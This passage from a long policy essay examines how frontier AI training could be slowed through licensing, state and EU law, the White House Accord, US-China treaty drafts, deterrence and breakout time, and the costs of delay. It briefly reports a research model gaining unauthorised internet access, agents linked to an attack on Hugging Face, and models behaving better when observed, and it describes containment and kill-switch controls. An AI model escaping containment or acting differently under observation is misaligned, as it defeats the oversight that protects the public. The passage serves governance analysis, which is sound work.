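1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%

over a year. If five companies each ran that risk independently, the chance of catastrophe within the year would be 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. The 1% was only an illustration, but a real limit would have to be far lower, and the lower it was, the harder it would be for an assessor to tell whether a company had met it.

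### Aircraft and reactors

Amodei takes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs in the United States, as his model for regulating AI. The FAA relies on tests that AI assessors can't yet match. A manufacturer can fly a prototype away from cities, and the aircraft performs the same whether or not an inspector is watching, while a language model might behave better when it is observed. An aircraft that fails its tests stays on the ground, but a model that fails is still a file that someone could steal.

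Nuclear power is a closer parallel to licensed training, because an American company needs permission to build a reactor as well as to run it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core is one accident in 10,000 years of operation. A ceiling of 1% a month would allow more than 1,000 times that risk each year, for a much worse outcome. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, but an assessor of superintelligence would have no such records, so any figure would be largely a personal judgement.

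Amodei thinks the most powerful AI systems may soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, and may need stricter rules than the ones he proposed in June.

### Capture, expertise and missing evidence

Critics suspect that AI companies want regulation that protects them from competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the June proposals would lead to accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

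Licensing would favour large companies in one respect, since they can most easily afford the lawyers and tests. A high threshold would exempt universities and small firms, but not a newcomer trying to reach the frontier. A limit on training would also bind the leading companies first, so a company that only wanted to protect its lead would have little reason to ask for one. Companies have more room to serve their own interests in the details of the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that a framework proposed by OpenAI covered overriding state laws in much more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors it depended on. By contrast, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free in most areas to go further than federal law, and that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from being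 sued for harm.

Governments also lack people who can judge an application. IFP describes policymakers as poorly equipped to measure or forecast progress in automated AI research. It recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body. As an alternative, Amodei would let the government authorise private organisations to do the testing. That would draw on more expertise, but officials would still have to tell good assessors from bad ones. Assessors who depended on developers for work would also have a reason to please them.

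A regulator with wide discretion could also abuse it. Lifland and colleagues warn that a limit on estimated risk is especially vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government because the estimates are subjective. A fixed list of requirements is harder to abuse, but it can miss the danger. Amodei says Anthropic has found that minor requirements in its own voluntary rules can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list.

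Good evidence about safety may not exist, even for assessors with excellent access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's August report and extensive other data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a licence had depended on that threshold, a regulator would have had no clear answer from the people who knew the models best. Scher and colleagues think the problem is worse for superintelligence, so they want a prohibition rather than a licence.

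### What the law requires in December 2026

Existing laws require disclosure, risk management and, in Illinois from 2028, audits.

| Rule | What it covers | Main duties | Power to stop a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | None stated, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model on the market |
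| California's SB 53 | Models above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP from developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | None |
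| White House Accord | The six companies that signed it | Internal controls, a safety team, an outside auditor, board oversight | None, and the Accord is voluntary |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so notice may be due before training ends. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission's strongest power is to keep a finished model out of the European market, but a company could still use that model inside an American laboratory.

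California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Besides the duties in the table, it protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal model use to the state. Compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts toward the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than that, so the law would not treat them as frontier models. The company would still need a safety framework if it had trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold.

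New York's law has the shortest reporting deadline of the three state laws. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An audit could reveal that a company had broken its safety rules, but the company would still write those rules itself.

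California came closer to regulating training in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely. No agency would have had to approve the run, but the state's attorney general could have asked a court to stop violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought that focusing on the largest models could give the public false confidence when smaller ones might be as dangerous. A later bill, SB 27, would cap research compute.

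The federal government can act quickly against a finished model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The order did not stop Anthropic from training new models.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that the document is about AI in general, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for the technology.

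*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor should check them again, and an independent board committee should see that the company fixes any problems. According to the Accord, it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

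*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies' deadlines. By 31 December, each company will form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

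The Accord covers training, unlike most of the duties in the state laws, but it gives no one the power to stop a training run. Stricter federal rules don't look imminent. The task force that agreed on the dates with the companies is supposed to prevent overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). It has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

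### Evaluators inside companies and voluntary pauses

Anthropic has gone further than the Accord by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team the same kind of access as an employee. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

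METR publishes its own conclusions, but Anthropic can redact some sensitive information. METR may then say that information was redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it. METR works at Anthropic by invitation and can only publish, whereas a bank supervisor can also call on a regulator with legal powers.

OpenAI has twice paused some of its own training. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the safeguards in place since then. Frontier models are trained without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system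 can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Each model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

A licensing authority could require much the same. OpenAI's experience suggests that a developer can stop a frontier training run and restart it within days, although OpenAI itself decided when to stop and what would justify resuming.

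Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model until January at the earliest to give itself time to strengthen security and alignment. It has also adopted Amodei's waiting period, but set it at only 14 days. Amodei calls such steps experiments, and would have the law require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude come between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous capabilities, as he supposes they might, 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

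### Why competition law may hinder a joint slowdown

OpenAI and Anthropic each acted alone, which competition law allows. Agreeing to slow down together would be legally riskier. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between rivals to delay better products could easily count as one. Jakub Pachocki's proposal for common limits on pretraining loss would be such a promise. Amodei writes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

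A good motive may not be a defence under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they justified a joint slowdown by the risks of racing. European competition law can also apply to agreements about technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit competition in cleaning diesel exhaust. A court might treat a slowdown for safety differently, because the carmakers were holding back a technology that protected the public, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that distinction.

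Common safety standards carry less legal risk than limits on output, and the Accord commits its signatories to meet regularly to develop them. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, helps lead the White House task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). His involvement may make a federal case less likely, but it would not stop state attorneys general or private companies from suing. Congress could remove the problem by exempting AI safety agreements from competition law, or by imposing the limit itself so that companies don't need to agree on one.

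### Public opinion

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Majorities of both parties' supporters said "too fast". In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

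Neither result shows how many people would accept a particular restriction. A 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute came closer because it covered superhuman AI. In that poll, 64% thought such AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable, while 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and people may answer differently after hearing the drawbacks of one.

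## International agreements: joining, enforcement and exit

A cap or licence binds only the companies a government can regulate, and few governments want to restrict their own companies while a rival country's companies continue. An agreement between states would have to make restraint the better choice for each state for as long as the limits lasted.

### The race as a game

Suppose two states must each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. If one gets there first and keeps the AI under control, it gains 10 points and its rival loses 10. If either races, there is also a chance p that the AI escapes control, which costs each state 100 points. When both race, each is equally likely to win, so the gains and losses cancel out on average. When both hold back, both score zero. The other expected scores are:

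- racing alone: 10(1 − p) − 100p
- holding back while the rival races: −10(1 − p) − 100p
- both racing: −100p

| Chance of catastrophe | Own choice | Score if the rival holds back | Score if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Hold back | 0 | −14.5 |
| 5% | Race | 4.5 | −5 |
| 20% | Hold back | 0 | −28 |
| 20% | Race | −12 | −20 |

When p is 5%, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and score −5, although both would score zero if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When p is 20%, each state does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint is stable, but so is a race once it has started. The switch happens when p passes one in eleven, or about 9%, because racing alone then scores less than zero.

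The scores are invented, and the threshold depends on them. If winning scored 50 points and losing scored minus 50, the threshold would be 33%. Both governments also have to share the fear. If one puts the risk at 5%, it will race, and a rival that puts it at 20% then does better to race too.

Verification does a different job in each case. At 20%, both states want restraint but neither can be sure of the other. If a state thinks there is a chance s that its rival is racing in secret, it should still hold back as long as

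(1 − s) × 100p > 10(1 − p)

The left side is the extra danger the state would create by racing, which is zero if its rival is already racing. The state can tolerate a suspicion of up to 60% when p is 20%, but only 10% when p is 10%, so the lower p requires much better inspections.

At 5%, each state would cheat if it could, but inspections can remove the incentive. Suppose a state that cheats scores 4.5 if nobody notices and −5 if its rival notices in time and starts racing too. Cheating then loses points on average if the rival has more than a 47% chance of noticing in time.

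People in the industry describe their own position similarly. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible.

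### What one country gains by stopping alone

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also stopped but nobody else did, the next country would probably need a couple of years. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. A country that stopped alone would therefore soon have to choose between resuming and falling behind.

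These estimates may understate what a pause would gain if Chinese companies rely on following American advances. In an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues that they do. He thinks slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too.

Distilling American models is one way to follow American AI developers. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). How much distillation helps is uncertain. In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official said Washington considers it the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed,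 but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Even if Chinese companies rely heavily on distillation, an American pause would not slow them immediately, because they could keep learning from existing American models. If half their speed came from distillation, they would still close most of a seven-month gap at nearly full speed, and drop to half speed only as they caught up. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore better evidence that a longer pause would slow everyone than that a short one would preserve the American lead.

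Anthropic bases a different policy on the same dependence. It wants the American government to disrupt distillation and tighten controls on chips so that democracies keep a commanding lead.

### Who would join the MIRI agreement, and who would run it

The executive council of the MIRI agreement acts only when both founding members, the United States and China, agree. It appoints the head of the technical body for four years, sets the budget and pays for it, and can amend the treaty without anyone else's vote. Other countries may suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects who could build superintelligence and that having few decision-makers lets the rules change quickly. The council could later admit other countries with leverage over AI development.

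Smaller countries would join partly for security and partly for access to AI. Only members could own or operate the chips and chip-making equipment that would concern inspectors, and export controls would keep both from non-members. This would be a strong incentive to join if the coalition included Taiwan and the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based.

The two leading countries do not have equal reasons to join. *Introducing Plan A* points out that an enforced tie would suit China, which is behind. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead. In the game above, any risk of catastrophe makes an agreement that both sides keep better than a race between equals. But a leader with a 75% chance of winning would prefer the agreement only if p were above about 5%. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman similarly objects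 to the AI Futures Project's plan because terms that suit Beijing may not suit Washington.

Surprise inspections are a weak point in the draft. Any member could request one, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision, up to 20 times a year. But the council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could veto one on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. The draft partly makes up for the veto by having each of the two countries run its own verification effort, with access to everything the technical body learns.

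Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once, so they outline one way to build up to it. The two countries would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Next, they would set up secure lines between officials, report confidentially each year on important AI systems and data centres, and give advance notice of large training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test the inspections before the full agreement took effect. This would let governments begin while they are only mildly worried, but training methods would keep improving during the early stages.

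### Sanctions, sabotage and air strikes

A country that suspected another of breaking the agreement would first ask for an explanation, due within five days. If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It could also recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing its chips and destroying its data centres by military force.

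Any member could take such action, without waiting for the council, if it had credible evidence that another country, inside or outside the agreement, was trying to build superintelligence. The draft presumes that unauthorised training above the limits has this aim, so the attacker would not have to prove intent. Except in an emergency, the attacker should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would also have to name its targets publicly and state what would end the attack, and it could not annex territory. The council would review the attack afterwards, but it needs consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

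The draft asks members not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions. No attacker could count on that restraint, especially if the target had nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues spell out the threat of attack because they think clear consequences deter better than implied ones. The threat is much more believable against a small state than against the United States or China, the agreement's founders. Between those two, the agreement would depend mainly on both governments continuing to want it.

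A member could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During the notice period, it would have to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It would still face attack if it later tried to build superintelligence.

### Plan A and mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project's Plan A assumes the same distrust but lets AI advance. From 2029, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and audit each other's data centres, while each regulated its own companies. They would set a common ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. According to *Introducing Plan A*, other countries would follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but would have little real voting power.

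The AI Futures Project relies on what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction" to stop the United States or China from breaking away. In the interview by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo describes switches that let each country shut down the other's data centres. Some data centres would also be located where the rival could easily reach them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. A country that left the agreement to race would then lose the chips it needed to do so.

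Friedman doubts that this would be stable. Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that can survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines, so neither side gains by striking first. Exposed data centres can't survive a first strike, so in a crisis or a false alarm, each government might hurry to seize or destroy the other's before losing its own. Friedman also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of countries with their own interests.

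The threat would also become harder to carry out as the plan succeeded. By the mid-2030s in the scenario, AI can do most white-collar jobs. A government that destroyed its rival's chips would probably lose its own in return, and with them much of its economy. This risk might make both sides careful, or it might convince one that the other would never attack.

Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that Plan A is only half a deal because it lacks procedures for making decisions. Plan A explains in detail how each government would monitor the other's chips and how each could destroy them. But if Washington wanted to raise the capability ceiling and Beijing refused, the threat of destruction would not settle which government should give way. The MIRI draft settles this by giving both governments a veto.

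### Deterrence without a treaty

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed that states deter one another with threats, without a common limit on training. They argue that if a state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres. They call this stalemate Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. To keep it stable, governments would tell one another how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

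The main attraction of MAIM is that rivals need not agree on a cap or trust a joint institution. But they would have to recognise a dangerous project in time, be able to stop it and be willing to risk retaliation. Recognising the project in time may be the hardest. A nuclear explosion is easy to detect, but OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. A foreign intelligence service would find it harder still to judge when a secret project had become dangerous.

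Deterrence would also have to work on every capable state. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack AI projects, because Russia can't otherwise compete. An understanding between the United States and China would not restrain Russia.

### Breakout time and the danger of escalation

Breakout time is how long a state would need, after openly leaving an agreement, to build the AI that the agreement forbids. It limits how long the other members have to respond. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

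Breakout could be much faster under the MIRI draft, because existing data centres would keep running. A country that expelled inspectors from sites with a million H100s, running at 40% of peak speed, could perform 10^27 operations in about 29 days. Superintelligence might well require several such runs and new methods, so breakout would probably take longer. But sanctions can take years to work, and a government with only months to act might see force as its only option.

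Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can continue using existing AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and political will would be enough.

They also suggest ways to lengthen the breakout time. The United States and China could fit each other's clusters with kill switches, move important data centres to third countries, or make chips that stop working unless several countries keep approving a licence. A country that lost its data centres this way would have to build new ones and find chips for them. Finke reports that developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months, though the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months.

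A short breakout time also makes a crisis more dangerous. If an attack works only in the first few weeks, a government has little time to learn whether its rival expelled the inspectors to train a forbidden model or because of an unrelated dispute. Chips that need a licence are safer in this respect than bombs or permanent kill switches, because other countries can renew the licence after a false alarm.

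### Cheating and leaving in arms control

Advocates of an AI treaty often point to nuclear arms control. The comparison is useful, but the record is mixed.

| Agreement | How members checked compliance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | No inspections | Some members broke it in spirit or outright, and Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | International inspections | North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed |
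| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | No inspections | The Soviet Union kept a secret weapons programme |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Satellites and other remote sensing | The United States left in 2002 to build missile defences |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Inspections and satellites | The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of violations |
| START I (1991) | Inspections, satellites and shared missile data | It ran for its full 15 years |
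| New START (2010) | Inspections, satellites and data exchanges | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Inspections and cameras | The United States left in 2018, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance |

The Soviet biological programme shows how seriously a state may violate an agreement when nobody checks. By contrast, inspectors with intelligence from member states found evidence of undeclared plutonium production in North Korea and undeclared uranium enrichment in Iran. But detecting a violation did not always stop it. North Korea kept its nuclear weapons despite UN Security Council sanctions.

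More of the agreements failed because a government openly decided that membership no longer served its interests than because a member cheated in secret. Better inspections would not have saved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty or the Iran deal. AI treaties could fail the same way, yet far more technical work has gone into detecting cheating than into giving members reasons to stay.

Force has had mixed results too. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran rebuilt its programme, and in June 2025 both countries bombed its nuclear sites.

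The nuclear treaties could also tolerate some failures. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear-armed states low, even though there are now nine. Scher and colleagues say nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, so an AI treaty with the same record would have failed. They cite these precedents to show that governments can accept such rules, but caution that a precedent does not prove the rules would work.

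### When the limits would end

None of the eight agreements that Finke examined specifies how members would know that it had served its purpose and should end, though most have terms for a state that wants to leave early. An AI agreement would need terms for both, because many of its supporters hope to build more advanced AI eventually.

The right conditions for lifting the limits depend on why countries signed. A government that feared losing control of AI would want evidence that researchers could align a superintelligence, while one that feared mass unemployment would want a plan for people who lost their jobs. If the agreement didn't state its purpose clearly, the second government could keep the limits in place even after researchers had satisfied the first.

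Finke judges possible conditions for ending the limits mainly by how well they reflect the level of danger, but also by how much control they leave to each state, how easily members can verify them, and whether they have precedent. A fixed end date is easy to check but unrelated to the danger, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race. A period without AI accidents is also easy to check, but accidents with today's models provide little evidence about stronger ones, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause one deliberately.

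Progress in safety research tracks the danger best, but experts haven't agreed on how to test that progress. Finke describes an early attempt that shows the difficulty. Paid testers attacked an AI system for 3,000 hours without finding a way to make it give harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days.

Finke therefore recommends signing first and writing the conditions later, while the limits are in force. The three plans would end their limits as follows:

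| Plan | Conditions for lifting the limits | Who decides | If they can't agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | May include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, expert consensus on the methods, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored AI project | The executive council, unanimously | The limits stay |
| Plan A | The ceiling rises in steps, stops at the level of top human experts, and rises again once AI systems are reliably aligned, perhaps around 2040 | The United States and China together | No clear procedure |
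| Finke | A new organisation proposes them within five years. They must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society | The member states | They may extend the limits for two years or end the agreement |

*Introducing Plan A* proposes a handover before anyone builds a superintelligence. Once governments were very certain that their AI systems were aligned, they would give those systems final control of things like nuclear weapons, so that nobody could use these in a coup. People would still decide ordinary policy. Building a superintelligence would require stronger evidence, and could wait until 2100 if the AI systems advised it. The plan's way out of the deal depends on the handover, but a government that distrusted its rival's AI might never agree to it.

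Plan A aims to finish within a decade or two because its designers doubt that the deal could last much longer. *Introducing Plan A* cites the expiry of New START and the short life of the Iran deal. If the designers are right, MIRI's agreement might collapse before alignment researchers have had the decades they may need.

The default outcome matters as much as the conditions. Finke's agreement ends by default, so a government that wanted to race could reject every proposal and wait. Under MIRI's terms, the limits continue by default, so either founder could keep them forever, even after experts had judged superintelligence safe. A country that was behind might do so just to stop its rival from pulling further ahead.

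The two proposals also disagree about how much notice a country must give before leaving. Finke suggests four months, based on the fastest construction of a data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. MIRI proposes 12 months, which would give the other members time to make sure the departing country could not build superintelligence. Finke's shorter period makes joining less risky for each state, but it also gives the other members less time to react to a breakout.

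### The American and Chinese positions in December 2026

The United States and China were talking about AI safety by December 2026, but had not agreed to limit training. Their disagreement over chips had become public in September, when Amodei published his case for pacing. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chip-making equipment to China. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Trump played down calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

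Less than two weeks later, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington. They established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to both governments' statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). According to the White House, both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement still used "AI", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

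In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release and ways to keep human judgement in command. He also expected the two countries to keep competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not reveal who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

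In early December, Amodei said he would support a global pause that included China and that inspectors could verify. He thought such a pause was very unlikely, and a lasting one even less likely. The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, asked about his remarks on 8 December, called for "a global governance framework based on broad consensus" but did not endorse a pause. Trump has rejected a pause, saying it would give China an edge.

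The dialogue and the incident channel resemble the early steps in the staged plan by Scher and colleagues. The next steps would be harder because each government would have to tell the other where its data centres are and when its companies are about to begin their largest training runs.

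## Costs of restriction and ways it could backfire

Limits on AI would do some harm even if every government kept to them. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI and would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they don't estimate how large those costs would be. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, also supports restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), but thinks it could do more harm than good if it concentrated power or gave up ground to authoritarian states.

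### Lives lost by waiting

Delay could lead to the deaths of people whom better medicine would have saved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book helped draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, now gives these deaths great weight. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that a superintelligence might find cures for all diseases, including the effects of ageing. He compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

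A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Deaths at that rate come to about 62 million a year. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would prevent all of them as soon as it arrived, and that a misaligned one would kill all 8 billion people. A year's delay then costs at most 62 million lives. If safety research during that year lowers the chance of catastrophe by d, it saves d × 8 billion lives on average. The two are equal when

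d = 62 million / 8 billion ≈ 0.8 percentage points

A year that lowered the risk from 20% to 19% would therefore be worth waiting for.

Delay is easier to justify if AI extends lives by less. If it added only ten years to each life, a year's delay would mean the loss of about 620 million years of life. A catastrophe would mean the loss of about 400 billion, because people would lose those ten years and the 40 or so that the average person has left anyway. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by just 0.16 percentage points.

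Bostrom assumes much larger gains. With the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Someone who had to choose between launching a superintelligence now and never having one would live longer on average by launching it, as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. But nobody has to make that choice, so Bostrom also works out how long people should wait if safety research steadily reduces the risk:

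t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here t is the best delay in years, p is the chance of catastrophe from launching today, r is the rate at which research reduces that chance, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is below 1, the best delay is zero.

Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, at 2.5%, because people have about 40 years left on average. Carlsmith thinks this is too high and uses 0.75%, the share of the world's population that dies each year. Carlsmith's figure is better for a short delay, because only deaths during the delay matter. It is also close to Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which comes to about 0.8% a year. Over a long delay, the rate would rise as today's population aged.

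People who care most about humanity's long-term survival would use a different rate, the chance that something else destroys civilisation while they wait. Carlsmith estimates this at about 0.1% a year, from dangers such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The table applies the formula to a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The calculation in the last row assumes that a safe superintelligence would remove the other dangers.

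| What people risk by waiting | Yearly rate | Best delay | Chance of catastrophe at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own deaths, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 8 months | 19% |
| Their own deaths, at Carlsmith's rate | 0.75% | 11 years | 6% |
| The end of civilisation from another cause | 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% |

The speed of safety research matters as much as the death rate. If research reduced the risk by only 1% a year, people concerned with their own lifespans should launch immediately at either death rate, because waiting would achieve too little. People concerned with humanity's survival should wait 79 years, so the central disagreement is about whose interests count.

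Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom leaves out future generations and misjudges what people alive today want. He suspects most people would think it mad to accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in exchange for living to 1,000. He argues that nobody should build a superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that the interests of existing people may be one part of a more plausible moral view, and that he wouldn't endorse a view based on those interests alone.

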